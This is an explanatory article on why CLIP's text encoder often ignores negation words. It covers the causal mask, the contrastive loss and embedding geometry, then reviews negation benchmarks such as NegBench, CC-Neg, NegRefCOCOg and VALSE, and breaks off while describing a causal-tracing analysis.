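# How CLIP's text encoder represents negation and instruction words, and why it often ignores them

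## How CLIP turns a caption into a vector and compares it with an image

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a pair of neural networks that OpenAI released in January 2021. The image encoder turns a picture into a single vector, an ordered list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder does the same for a caption. Both kinds of embedding are in one shared space, where a picture and a caption that belong together should be close to each other. Many other systems now use CLIP. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) mentions sorting pictures into categories without further training, searching for pictures by text, steering image generators, and supplying the visual input of larger models that answer questions about images.

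CLIP's text encoder is known to handle negation poorly. In a search such as "a plain blue shirt with no logos", CLIP typically fails to act on the "no", as Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*. Words that deny something, such as "no", "not" and "without", are called negators, and a caption that says something is absent is a negated caption. Affirmation bias is the tendency to match a caption to whatever it mentions, even if the caption denies it. CLIP has related problems with instruction words such as "remove" or "forget", which command an operation instead of describing a scene.

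Why this happens depends on what the text encoder does with a sentence, so it helps to follow one caption, "a kitchen with no toaster", all the way through. The primary source for the design is the paper that introduced CLIP, by Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. The sizes below belong to ViT-B/32, one of the smaller models that OpenAI released. (The name describes the image half: a "base" vision transformer that cuts pictures into patches of 32 by 32 pixels.)

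### From words to token states

The encoder first splits the caption into tokens, which are words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually get their own token, while the encoder splits rarer ones into several. Hugging Face's *CLIP* documentation lists 49,408 vocabulary entries and 77 token positions. The main text of the 2021 paper gives 49,152 and 76, but its table of model settings has the larger vocabulary and the released code has 77 positions.

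If each word in "a kitchen with no toaster" counts as one token, the caption fills seven places, including a start marker before the words and the end-of-text token that closes every caption. Padding fills the remaining 70.

The encoder now looks up each token in a table and gets a vector of 512 numbers. The vector for "toaster" is the same wherever the word appears in the sentence, so these vectors don't record word order. To record it, the encoder adds a position code to each token's vector. The position codes are 77 more learned vectors, one for each position.

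These codes matter more than one might expect. Lavoie and colleagues added one to five copies of "This is a photo." to the start of image descriptions averaging about 47 tokens. The added sentences carried no information and the text still fit within the token limit, but retrieval (finding the picture that goes with a text, or the reverse) got worse for OpenAI's CLIP and the three related models tested. Swapping the first two sentences of a description also hurt retrieval in all four. A negator late in a long description might therefore have less effect than one near the start, although the experiment did not test negators. Most captions are far shorter than these descriptions; those in COCO, a standard collection of captioned photos, average 13.5 tokens.

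The 77 vectors then pass through 12 layers. In each layer a step known as self-attention moves information between places, and a small feed-forward network then reworks the vector at each place separately. Both steps add their result to the vector already there, so each token has a state that builds up with depth. Eight attention "heads" work side by side in every layer, each on vectors of 64 numbers. For the token at place $i$, a head computes a weight for every place $j$:

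$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{64} + m_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{64} + m_{il})}$$

Here the head computes the vector $q_i$ (the query) from the state at position $i$ and the vector $k_j$ (the key) from the state at position $j$. A large product between them means that position $j$ holds information relevant to position $i$. The head then sums information from all positions in proportion to these weights.

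The mask $m_{ij}$ is zero when $j$ is at or before $i$, and minus infinity when $j$ comes after. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a token takes in nothing from the words that follow it. A copy of OpenAI's code in the documentation of Backprop, a Python library, shows the encoder building this mask as a triangle of minus infinities. Radford and colleagues used the mask to keep open the option of starting from an already trained language model, or of training the encoder to predict the next word as a side task. Google's comparable model ALIGN uses a text encoder without such a mask.

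In "a kitchen with no toaster", the mask prevents the state at "no" from using information from "toaster", which comes later. The state at "no" is the same vector at every layer in "a kitchen with no ceiling", so it cannot record what the caption denies. The encoder has to combine "no" with its object at "toaster" or a later token, where information from both words is available.

In "the toaster is not on the counter", "toaster" comes before "not", so its state is identical to the one in "the toaster is on the counter". Training cannot change this while the causal mask is in place. Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt (2024) rely on the same fact in *How and where does CLIP process negation?* when they swap internal states between captions, since changing the state at a negator cannot affect the tokens before it.

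Whether a word uses what the mask allows is a separate question. *TIE* (2026), a study of image generation, has some evidence on the similar case of adjectives. It blocked attention to an attribute word at one layer of CLIP's text encoder at a time, then generated a picture from each result. Blocking the first layer often weakened or removed the attribute in the picture, while blocking a later layer had much less effect. So an adjective does pass its content to other tokens early in the encoder. "No" comes before "toaster" just as "red" would, so the same route is at least available to it.

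### One vector for the caption, or one for every token

After the last layer, the encoder holds 77 states of 512 numbers each. CLIP keeps only the state at the end-of-text token, which the code finds by its token number, the highest in the vocabulary. This token comes after every word of the caption, so the mask allows its state to depend on all of them, including a late "not". The encoder then rescales the state with layer normalisation and multiplies it by a learned projection matrix to produce the caption's embedding, which is also 512 numbers long.

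The image encoder of ViT-B/32 takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cuts it into 49 patches, runs them through its own 12 layers and projects the result to 512 numbers. The two encoders exchange no information, so the text encoder turns "no toaster" into a vector without access to the photo, and the image encoder can't use the caption to look for a toaster.

Only then does CLIP compare them, using cosine similarity:

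$$s(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert \, \lVert t \rVert}$$

where $v$ is the image embedding and $t$ the caption embedding. The value is 1 when both vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the lengths means that only direction counts. Text search ranks pictures by this number. Classification goes the other way: it takes one picture and several captions ("a photo of a snake", "a photo of a turtle") and picks the caption with the highest value.

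In practice the differences between captions' cosines are small, and CLIP magnifies them. It multiplies each cosine by 100 and turns the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each result and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. An example on the page of OpenAI's *CLIP* repository compares a diagram with three captions. "A diagram" gets 99.3 per cent, "a dog" 0.4 and "a cat" 0.3. The odds of about 236 to 1 between "a diagram" and "a dog" come from a cosine gap of only 0.055. A gap of 0.01 would give odds of 2.7 to 1, and a gap of 0.001 would give nearly even odds, so adding "no" to a caption has almost no practical effect if it changes the cosine by only 0.001.

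Many image generators do not use the single embedding. Stable Diffusion v1-1 instead takes the "non-pooled output" of the text encoder in a larger model, ViT-L/14, according to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*. This output contains the states at all 77 positions, or 59,136 numbers, while a search engine built on the same encoder would get 768. Even the padding is of some use, because the encoder lets padding positions attend to the words. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the states at those positions therefore carry content from the caption too.

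The single embedding can reflect the whole sentence, including a negator, but the per-token states for words before the negator cannot. In "the toaster is not on the counter", for example, the state for "toaster" is computed without "not". An image generator receives that state along with the others, so a finding about how CLIP handles negation in search may not apply to image generation, or vice versa.

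### What the training objective rewards

CLIP's weights come from a training objective known as the contrastive loss. Training goes through 400 million pictures and captions from the internet in batches, and Radford and colleagues used very large ones, of $N$ = 32,768 pairs. For each picture in a batch, the loss asks how well the model can pick out its own caption from all the captions in the batch:

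$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}\to\text{text}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s(v_i,t_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(v_i,t_j)/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption $t_i$ for picture $v_i$. When that probability is near 1, its logarithm is near 0 and the pair adds almost nothing to the loss. A model that guessed at random would have a loss of about 10.4, the natural logarithm of 32,768. A second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}\to\text{image}}$, uses the probability of the right picture for each caption, and the full loss is the average of the two terms. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the model separates close scores. Training adjusts it along with the weights. Its inverse, $1/\tau$, starts at about 14 and is 100 in the released models, which explains the factor of 100.

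The loss falls when a true pair scores higher than the mismatched pairs in its batch, and it contains no term for grammar or truth. The gradient on a wrong caption's score is proportional to the probability the model currently gives that caption, so for a photo of a kitchen, a caption about a football match hardly matters, whereas a caption about another kitchen matters a lot. The encoder therefore learns to encode whatever distinguishes the captions in a batch and can neglect the rest without raising the loss. Captions that differ only in a "no" seldom appear in the same batch.

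### What "no" would have to do to the score

Suppose a search engine holds three photos: a kitchen without a toaster, a kitchen with one, and a beach. For the query "a kitchen with no toaster", the first photo should score highest because it is the only one that shows a kitchen and has no toaster. An encoder that ignored "no" could rank the other kitchen above it, while one that gave "no" too much weight could rank the beach above it, since the beach has no toaster either.

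Classification also requires CLIP to rank captions for a given image. "A kitchen with a toaster" should score higher than "a kitchen with no toaster" for the photo with the toaster, and lower for the photo without one.

Can a single vector do this? Simple algebra says that it can, at least for one denial. Let $k$ be the embedding of "a kitchen" and $t$ that of "a toaster", and let the embedding of the negated caption point in the direction of $k - \lambda t$, for some positive number $\lambda$. Its score for a picture $v$ is then proportional to $k \cdot v - \lambda\,(t \cdot v)$, which rises with kitchens and falls with toasters. Take some invented but plausible similarities:

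| Photo | Similarity to "a kitchen" | Similarity to "a toaster" | Score with $\lambda$ = 0.5 | Score with $\lambda$ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, no toaster | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.21 | −0.24 |
| Kitchen with toaster | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.17 | −0.48 |
| Beach | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.07 | −0.18 |

With $\lambda$ at 0.5, the images are ranked correctly. At 3, the beach ranks first. Toasters and kitchens go together, so even the kitchen without a toaster has some similarity to "a toaster", and subtracting too much of that similarity also removes the similarity to a kitchen. At 0, the two kitchens tie. With a negative $\lambda$, which is what affirmation bias amounts to, the kitchen with the toaster ranks first.

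Sammani and colleagues are more pessimistic about the format, arguing that one vector per picture and one per caption cannot reliably handle basic matching, attributes, spatial relations and negation all at once. That is plausible for long descriptions, which have to fit many objects and relations into the same 512 numbers. The algebra shows only that the format can, in principle, represent a single "no".

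The geometry of the embedding space also makes negation hard to represent. Because cosine similarity ignores length, each embedding can be treated as a point on a sphere. *SpaceVLM* (2025) reports that embeddings referring to the same visual concept, such as "dog", fill a compact region of that sphere. "Toaster" can have such a region, but "no toaster" covers the rest of the sphere, including beaches and dogs, and has no typical image at its center for a caption's embedding to match. The "kitchen" part of the caption narrows the search to relevant images, so a fix that strengthened "no" at the expense of the other words would work poorly.

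### Three faults behind the same wrong picture

When a search for "a kitchen with no toaster" brings up toasters, the mistake could have arisen in more than one place.

The encoder may fail to register the negator, in which case nothing in the end-of-text state for "a kitchen with no toaster" reliably separates it from the state for "a kitchen with a toaster". A simple classifier can test this if it is trained on the states of many such caption pairs to predict which captions contain a negation. Even if the classifier succeeds, the states may record only that the word "no" is present and not what it applies to, which is the difference between "a kitchen with no toaster" and "a toaster with no kitchen".

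Alternatively, the encoder may register the negator while the caption's match with an image barely changes. Let $\delta$ be the embedding of the negated caption minus that of its affirmative twin, both scaled to length 1. For an image embedding $v$, also of length 1, adding "no" changes the score by $\delta \cdot v$. Suppose this change is 0.02 for every picture in the collection, with or without a toaster. A classifier could still pick out the negated captions from their text embeddings, perhaps without error, but the order of the search results would not change. For the negation to be useful, $\delta \cdot v$ has to be lower for pictures that show a toaster than for those that don't, and testing that requires pictures as well as text.

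The remaining possibility is that the encoder represents the negation but passes it to a system that cannot act on it. An image generator learns to draw what its text input describes. Even if the encoder's state at "toaster" clearly marks the negation, the generator must also have learned that this mark means leaving something out. One can test this by replacing either the encoder or the generator and keeping the other fixed, for instance by giving the same generator a text encoder that handles negation well. Instruction words can fail for the same reason. A search engine that receives "remove the toaster" can rank its photos by their similarity to that phrase, but it cannot remove anything from them, however faithfully the encoder represents the verb.

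## NegBench: testing CLIP on captions that say what is absent

Testing whether "no" changes how well CLIP matches a caption to a picture requires photos with captions that correctly say what is missing from them. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) introduced NegBench, a test set of this kind with 79,239 items in 18 variations. Later papers on CLIP and negation routinely report scores on it.

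### Building the captions

Most of the real photos come from COCO and VOC2007, two sets of everyday pictures. Annotators have marked the visible objects in both, using a list of 80 kinds for COCO and 20 for VOC2007. For each photo, Alhamoud and colleagues choose some objects that are present and some that are absent but plausible there. They judge plausibility by counting how often each pair of objects appears in the same picture, so a photo of a person at a table may get a caption with "no fork", but probably not one with "no giraffe". NegBench also includes short video clips, as well as chest X-rays, which a later section covers.

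The retrieval task starts from an ordinary caption and adds a negated statement before or after it, such as "There is no fork in the image." A language model, LLaMA 3.1, then rewrites the result to sound more natural. CLIP has to find the caption's photo among 5,000 COCO photos. The score is recall at 5, the share of captions whose photo is among CLIP's top five.

In the multiple-choice task, CLIP gets one photo and four captions, and its answer is the caption with the highest similarity. The captions follow three patterns:

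- affirmative: "This image includes A"
- negated: "This image does not include B"
- hybrid: "This image includes A but not ..."

Only one of the four captions is true. The other three are hard negatives, which differ from the true caption only in what they affirm or deny. In one VOC2007 question, the photo has a motorbike and no person, and the correct caption says there is no person. The wrong captions say that there is a person, that there is no motorbike, and that there is a person but no motorbike.

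Two real photos of kitchens differ in much more than whether they show a toaster. Alhamoud and colleagues therefore also used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pairs of pictures meant to differ by a single object. One pair shows an armadillo with a cactus and an armadillo without one. For the second picture, they entered "cactus" as a negative prompt, a separate field that names what the generator should avoid. They checked both pictures with OWL-ViT, an object detector that accepts any object name. The generator makes each picture from a separate prompt, so the two may also differ in background details.

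Alhamoud and colleagues give the size of this set as 10,000 pairs in one place and 10,000 images in another. The image figure fits better, because there are 10,000 questions per task before paraphrasing. Every item except the X-ray questions appears in both a template and a paraphrased version, so NegBench contains roughly 42,000 distinct problems, about half of which use synthetic pictures.

### Scores on retrieval and multiple choice

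With the original COCO captions, OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 ranks the right photo in its top five 54.8 per cent of the time. Adding a negation to the caption lowers this to 48.0 per cent. Two models of the same size that other groups trained on public data lose 7.6 and 7.7 points. On video clips, CLIP drops from 50.6 to 45.8 per cent. The drops are larger on the synthetic pairs, reaching 23 points for NegCLIP, a retrained version of CLIP.

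The negation added to the caption is true of the photo, so a model that handled it correctly should do at least as well as before. The 7-point drop is therefore a failure, but negation may not explain all of it. Longer captions can hurt retrieval even when the extra words carry no information, as Lavoie and colleagues found when they repeated "This is a photo."

Random guessing on the multiple-choice questions would score 25 per cent. Most of the CLIP-type models that Alhamoud and colleagues tested score at or slightly above that, and the highest score among them is 39 per cent, for OpenAI's CLIP on COCO. LLaVA, a chatbot-style model that processes the captions with a full language model, does much better.

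The published scores for CLIP do not all agree. A table in the appendix of the same paper gives 16.27 per cent for the COCO questions instead of 39. *TNG-CLIP* (2025), a paper about retraining, reports 16.28 per cent, with 21.9 on affirmative answers, 16.9 on negated ones and 10.0 on hybrids. Its retrieval scores for CLIP match those in Alhamoud and colleagues' main results, which suggests that the model is the same and the questions or the scoring changed.

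A re-measurement in *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, November 2026) supports the higher figure. Averaged over all 24 orders of the four options, the results were 39.3 per cent on COCO and 38.7 per cent on VOC2007. The paper also found the same fall in retrieval, from 54.8 to 47.9. The top-ranked photo was correct for 30.4 per cent of the original captions and 25.0 per cent of the negated ones.

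The average of 39 per cent combines very different results for affirmative, hybrid and negated answers. On VOC2007, Alhamoud and colleagues report 82 per cent when the correct caption is affirmative and 3 per cent when it is negated. Pokhrel and colleagues report almost identical figures for the same dataset, 82.6 and 3.3 per cent. On COCO, they measured 69.1 per cent for affirmative answers, 39.3 for hybrid ones and 6.8 for negated ones.

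Bigger and newer models do no better. Alhamoud and colleagues compared three sizes of CLIP, with image encoders of 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and found no gain in negation from size. They also tried SigLIP, a Google model that scores each image-caption pair separately during training instead of against the whole batch, and AIMV2, an Apple image encoder with a text encoder trained to match it. Neither beat the baseline CLIP models. Pokhrel and colleagues' measurements include SigLIP 2, the successor to SigLIP, and versions of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion pairs:

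| Model | Recall at 5, original captions | Recall at 5, negated captions | Multiple choice, COCO | Multiple choice, VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 54.8 | 47.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 60.0 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 70.4 | 63.4 | 25.5 | 25.3 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (LAION-2B) | 72.8 | 66.3 | 30.3 | 32.1 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 64.4 | 28.9 | 30.8 |
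| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 76.9 | 70.8 | 25.1 | 24.5 |

All figures are percentages. The models that are better at matching photos to captions are not better at handling negation. Ordinary retrieval improves by 22 points between the first row and the last, but adding a negation lowers the score by 6 to 8 points in every row. On multiple choice, the small OpenAI model from 2021 is level with the larger OpenAI model and ahead of all the others.

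### Why negated answers score below chance

A model that simply failed to understand negated captions might be expected to score 25 per cent by guessing, so a score of 3 per cent means that something pushes it away from the right answer. Alhamoud and colleagues attribute this to affirmation bias.

In a made-up question, the photo has a dog on a sofa and no cat. Suppose its similarity is 0.27 to "dog" and 0.19 to "cat", and a scorer uses only the nouns in each caption, averaging the photo's similarity to them. The last column of the table uses a scorer that also subtracts 0.06 from any caption that contains only a denial.

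| Option | True? | Nouns only | With 0.06 off for a pure denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| "does not include a cat" | Yes | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| "includes a cat" | No | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| "does not include a dog" | No | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| "includes a cat but not a dog" | No | 0.23 | 0.23 |

The noun scorer picks "does not include a dog" because a dog is visible. The correct caption names the one thing missing from the photo, so it ties for last place. Subtracting a penalty for the negator changes which wrong answer wins, but the correct one is still last. No fixed penalty or bonus can help, because "does not include a cat" and "does not include a dog" contain the same negator and differ only in the noun. A model can answer this question correctly only if the effect of "not" depends on the photo. In the notation of the previous section, $\delta \cdot v$ must be lower for the dog caption than for the cat caption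 by more than 0.08, the gap between the two nouns' scores.

The other kinds of question are easier for these crude scorers. When the correct answer is "includes a dog", the noun scorer has a tie between that and "does not include a dog" and gets half of such questions right. Any penalty for "not" breaks the tie the right way. When the correct answer is "includes a dog but not a cat", the noun scorer picks "does not include a dog" and is always wrong. With the penalty, that option drops to 0.21 and the two hybrids tie at 0.23, which gives 50 per cent. These predictions can be set beside Pokhrel and colleagues' results for CLIP:

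| Correct answer | Nouns only | Nouns with penalty | CLIP on COCO | CLIP on VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 50 | 100 | 69.1 | 82.6 |
| Hybrid | 0 | 50 | 39.3 | 59.0 |
| Negated | 0 | 0 | 6.8 | 3.3 |

CLIP's results on COCO lie between the two scorers for affirmative and hybrid answers, and close to zero for negated ones. It looks as if "not" lowers the score somewhat, but by about the same amount whatever the photo shows. The penalty might not reflect any grasp of negation, because captions with "not" are unusual and an affirmative sentence may resemble the training captions more. The 59 per cent for hybrids on VOC2007 is higher than a fixed penalty can explain, so CLIP has some preference for the caption that negates the right object. This preference could come from word order, if the object named first counts for more.

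Pokhrel and colleagues also ran a control that supports the noun explanation, in which they paired each question with a photo from a different question. CLIP's overall accuracy on COCO fell from 39.3 to 17.7 per cent. But on questions whose correct answer is negated, accuracy rose from 6.8 to 17.6 per cent on COCO and from 3.3 to 16.4 per cent on VOC2007. With the wrong photo, the objects named in the false denials are often absent, so they no longer raise those captions' scores.

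The same bias appears in search. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) reports that CLIP accurately retrieves pictures of a class when given the text "this is not a photo of a" followed by the class name.

Alhamoud and colleagues looked for the cause in CLIP's text embeddings. They wrote 24 affirmative and 24 negated templates, filled them with object names, and plotted the embeddings using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the points vary most. CLIP's affirmative and negated captions overlapped. In a Sentence Transformer, a model trained only on text, they separated cleanly, with one axis for the object and another for negation. The researchers conclude that CLIP does not distinguish positive from negative statements. The plot does not establish this, because it shows only the few directions with the most variation, and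 a small but consistent difference between the two kinds of caption could lie along another direction.

### When a suitable photo counts as wrong

The retrieval task counts only one photo per caption as correct, the one the caption was written for. Sammani and colleagues object that many other photos often fit just as well. One NegBench caption describes a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight, and COCO has many such photos. If CLIP ranks another empty kitchen first, the benchmark records a failure. These unmarked correct matches are called false negatives, and they arise because the pipeline writes each caption from one photo and never checks it against the other 4,999.

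To get around this, Sammani and colleagues replaced the fixed answers with a model judge, a multimodal language model that answers questions about the pictures CLIP retrieves. A language model first turns each query into two yes/no questions. For "a kitchen with no toaster", they might be:

1. Is this a kitchen? The answer should be yes.
2. Is there a toaster in it? The answer should be no.

The judge gets the second question only if the first answer is yes, and a picture counts as correct if it passes both. Without the first question, a model could pass by returning a photo of a beach for this query. The judges were versions of Qwen3-VL, an openly available model.

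On NegBench's 5,000 photos, the largest judge accepted 47.2 per cent of CLIP's top-ranked results on the first question and 40.3 per cent on both. NegBench itself marked only 24 per cent as correct. If the judge is reliable, CLIP's top result was suitable but marked wrong for at least 16 in every 100 queries, or about two fifths of the queries where CLIP ranked a suitable photo first.

The two acceptance rates also show that this test measures little about negation. Dividing 40.3 by 47.2 gives 85 per cent, so when CLIP's top result fits the scene, it also lacks the denied object about 85 per cent of the time. CLIP is unlikely to achieve this by understanding "no", since it gets only 3 to 7 per cent on negated multiple-choice answers. More likely, most photos of the scene lack the object anyway. If 15 per cent of the pictures of skateboarders in a park contain a handbag, a search that ignored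 "no handbag" would still return a handbag-free picture 85 per cent of the time.

About 60 of every 100 top results from CLIP fail. About 53 of those do not fit the scene, and only 7 fit the scene but contain the denied object. Replacing those 7 with suitable pictures would raise the joint score by just 7 points, while better scene matching could raise it by far more. NegCLIP's top result fits the scene 62.0 per cent of the time, and both fits the scene and lacks the denied object 53.1 per cent of the time. This joint score is nearly 13 points higher than CLIP's, but when NegCLIP finds the right kind of scene, it avoids the denied object 86 per cent of the time, almost the same rate as CLIP.

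Negation may still be behind some of the 53, because "no fork" can pull in pictures of forks that have nothing to do with the rest of the caption. Pokhrel and colleagues have evidence for this. When they deleted the negated phrase from the caption and searched with the rest, recall at 5 rose from 47.9 to 53.6 per cent, close to the 54.8 per cent of the original captions. Deleting the phrase therefore recovered about four fifths of the loss, even though the system no longer had any information about what should be absent.

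*Know-Thy-Not* (2026) describes this difference as one between *diluting* the denied word, so that it no longer attracts the wrong pictures, and *rejecting* pictures that contain the object. In NegBench's COCO gallery the denied object seldom appears with the affirmed one, so dilution is enough for a near-optimal score. *Know-Thy-Not* therefore introduces COCO-Confusion, a test where every gallery includes pictures that show both objects. A typical query asks for a car but no traffic light, and some of the pictures have both. The test has 2,690 checked pairs across 4,708 images. NegBench's synthetic pairs have the same advantage, since the picture of the armadillo with a cactus always competes with the one without. This may be why recall falls further on them.

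The false negatives distort the recall scores more than they distort the 7-point fall, because ordinary COCO captions have false negatives too and the fall compares the same photos under both kinds of caption. The model judge also has weaknesses. Sammani and colleagues rely on such models being generally good at simple questions about pictures. Their 8-billion-parameter judge gave 46.7 and 39.4 per cent, within a point of the larger one, but the two come from the same family and may share mistakes.

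### Earlier tests that a model could pass without the picture

Two earlier benchmarks also included negation, and both have a simpler flaw. *CREPE* (2022) tests whether models can tell a true caption from distractors. In one part of it, a program makes the distractors by adding "no" or "not" by rule, and the results are often barely English, such as "Street not has on side a tree". Human checkers rated only about 70 per cent of this part as correct.

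CC-Neg, by Singh and colleagues, has captions in better English. They used Google's language model PaLM 2 to break a true caption into a subject and the things connected with it, choose one at random, and rewrite the caption to negate it. "A woman walks her dog on the beach" becomes "A woman walks on the beach without her dog". The set has 228,246 images, each with its true caption and a negated one. A model is right if it gives the true caption the higher score, so guessing gets 50 per cent. CLIP got 66.4 per cent, while BLIP and FLAVA, two other models that match images with text, got 63.5 and 60.8. Accuracy fell as captions mentioned more things, and most models were at chance level on the longest ones.

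In both tests the negated caption is always the false one. A rule that picks the caption without a negator would score 100 per cent without using the image. So would a scorer that subtracted a large enough fixed amount from every caption with a negator, although no such deduction could get the dog question right. CLIP's 66.4 per cent therefore shows only that negated captions tend to score lower than true ones. Some of that difference may not come from the negator, because the rewriting can also remove other words. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, "A city street with colorful billboards" becomes "A city street without billboards", which also loses "colorful".

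*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how serious such clues are in general. The researchers had two text-only programs, one that rates how plausible a sentence is and one that checks grammar, choose the better caption. These programs beat all 17 CLIP models in the comparison on 9 of 10 existing tests. Hsieh and colleagues then built a cleaner benchmark and left out negation, because "no" or "not" would give away the wrong caption however well it was written.

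They also recreated the CREPE-style negation questions with COCO photos. CLIP scored 76.9 per cent and people scored 99.3. A copy of CLIP with extra training on such distractors reached 99.5. On the cleaner benchmark, that copy scored 85.0 per cent on questions where one word of the caption had changed, about the same as the 84.8 per cent for a copy with the same training but no distractors. The distractors had probably taught it little more than to treat a caption with a negator as wrong.

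NegBench does not have this flaw, since two thirds of its correct multiple-choice answers contain a negator, but it does have some textual clues. In the dog question above, exactly one of the four options is true. "Does not include a dog" can't be the only true one, because either "includes a cat" or "does not include a cat" must also be true. The hybrid can't be the only true one either, because "includes a cat" would also be true. Someone who had never seen the photo could therefore rule out two options and be right half the time. Nothing suggests that CLIP does this, since it scores each caption separately, but a model trained on many questions of this type might learn a simpler version of the pattern.

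### A test in which every query contains a negator

Park, Lee and colleagues introduced the NegRefCOCOg benchmark in *Know "No" Better*. The model is given one text and chooses which of two images matches it. Every text contains a negator, so the model can't use the negator's presence as a clue to the answer. The texts come from RefCOCOg, a dataset of phrases that people wrote to pick out one object in a photo that has several of the same kind. To tell similar objects apart, the writers often mentioned what one of them lacked, as in "a couch on the floor in front of a wall with no windows".

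For each phrase, Park and colleagues cut out the part of the photo with the correct object and another part with a different object of the same kind. The model gets a point if the phrase's embedding is closer to the correct cut-out. In this example, both cut-outs would show a couch, so matching the noun "couch" isn't enough to tell them apart. The negations are also more varied than NegBench's, since people also wrote that someone is "not looking away" or that a chair is "not behind the laptop". VALSE, an older test that the next section uses, also includes true negated captions but covers only "no" and only whether an object exists.

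Four sizes of CLIP score between 57.05 and 58.64 per cent on NegRefCOCOg, where chance is 50. The test has 440 phrases, so the best and worst models differ by only seven of them. Random guessing would usually score within about five points of 50, so CLIP does slightly better than luck would explain. Even this small margin may not come from handling the negator, because many phrases also contain affirmative details. For example, "on the floor" could help CLIP identify the right couch even if it ignored "no windows".

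Pokhrel and colleagues sorted the phrases by what they deny. CLIP was right on 61.0 per cent of the 246 that deny an object's existence, 56.9 per cent of the 58 about an attribute or state, 51.8 per cent of the 83 about an event, such as someone not looking at the camera, and 45.5 per cent (10) of the 22 about a relation between objects. The smaller groups can't be compared with any confidence, but nothing here suggests that CLIP handles "not" better when it applies to actions or positions.

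Park and colleagues also tested CLIP on a task closer to ordinary classification. They used CelebA, a set of face photos labelled for 40 attributes such as eyeglasses, and had the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 choose between a positive and a negative description, for example "a photo of a person wearing glasses" and "a photo of a person not wearing glasses". To stop common attributes from distorting the result, they averaged the accuracy on faces with the attribute and faces without it. CLIP scored 60.8 per cent, where guessing gives 50. With the same style of caption, it scores 73.4 per cent when choosing among 1,000 object categories.

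A model that only applied a fixed penalty for "not" would score exactly 50 here, because it would always choose the positive description, which is right for every face with glasses and wrong for every face without. The extra 10.8 points mean that, for at least some attributes, the gap between the two descriptions' scores changes in the right direction with the face in the photo.

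## Tracing the word "no" through the text encoder's layers

CLIP's results on the face photos imply that some information about a negation word reaches the end-of-text token. Quantmeyer and colleagues traced the word "no" through the encoder's layers to see how that information gets there and whether the route explains CLIP's mistakes.

### Sentence pairs that differ by one word

They needed pairs of sentences that are identical apart from the negator. *VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) had introduced a benchmark with such pairs. Its "existence" part uses Visual7W, a collection of questions and answers about photos. If the question is "How many animals are shown?" and the answer is 0, the true caption is "There are no animals shown." Deleting "no" gives the false caption, or foil. If the answer is one or more, the plain sentence is true and the one with "no" is the foil.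 The two cases are about equally common. Three people checked each item against its photo, and 505 of the 534 candidates passed.

CLIP is correct when it rates the true caption as more similar to the photo than the false one (the foil), so guessing scores 50 per cent. Parcalabescu and colleagues measured 66.9 per cent for CLIP, and Quantmeyer and colleagues 69.1. A scorer that simply subtracted a fixed amount from every sentence containing "no" would be right only when the foil contains "no", which is about half the time, so such a penalty alone can't explain CLIP's scores.

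Some of CLIP's margin over chance may have nothing to do with the photo, however. Parcalabescu and colleagues also gave the sentence pairs to GPT-1 and GPT-2, early language models that receive only text, and took the sentence each model rated more probable as its answer. GPT-1 scored 61.8 per cent and GPT-2 58.0. Presumably some nouns go with one answer more than the other ("There are no people." is a recurring true caption). CLIP could benefit from the same pattern if the likelier sentence has an embedding that is closer to photos in general. CLIP's lead over GPT-1 is only 5 to 7 points, smaller than its lead over random guessing.

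The task is solvable, since ViLBERT 12-in-1, whose text and image halves exchange information, scored 95.6 per cent. That exchange isn't enough by itself, because the original ViLBERT also has it and scored 65.5 per cent.

### Copying one internal state at a time

Quantmeyer and colleagues adapted causal tracing, a method that Kevin Meng and others had used to find where language models store facts. They ran the encoder on the sentence without "no", but replaced one internal state with the state the encoder produces at the same place for the sentence with "no". If the score moved towards that of the "no" sentence, the inserted state was carrying the negation.

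Both sentences must have the same number of tokens, or their positions won't line up. "There are giraffes" is one token shorter than "There are no giraffes", so the researchers changed it to "There are some giraffes". They dropped 15 items that didn't fit this pattern, which left 490. CLIP's accuracy hardly changed, at 68.6 per cent.

For a photo of giraffes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run both sentences and compute their similarity to the photo. The true caption's score minus the foil's is $d$. Save the state at every position after every layer of the "no" run.
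2. Run the "some" sentence again. At one layer $l$ and one position $p$, overwrite the state with the saved one, and let the remaining layers continue from there.
3. Compute the similarity of the resulting embedding to the photo, $S^*$, and subtract it from the original score of the "some" sentence. The difference is $d^*$.
4. Repeat for every combination of layer and position.

The causal tracing effect is the share of the original gap that a single replaced state brings back:

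$$\text{CTE}(l,p) = \frac{d^*}{d}$$

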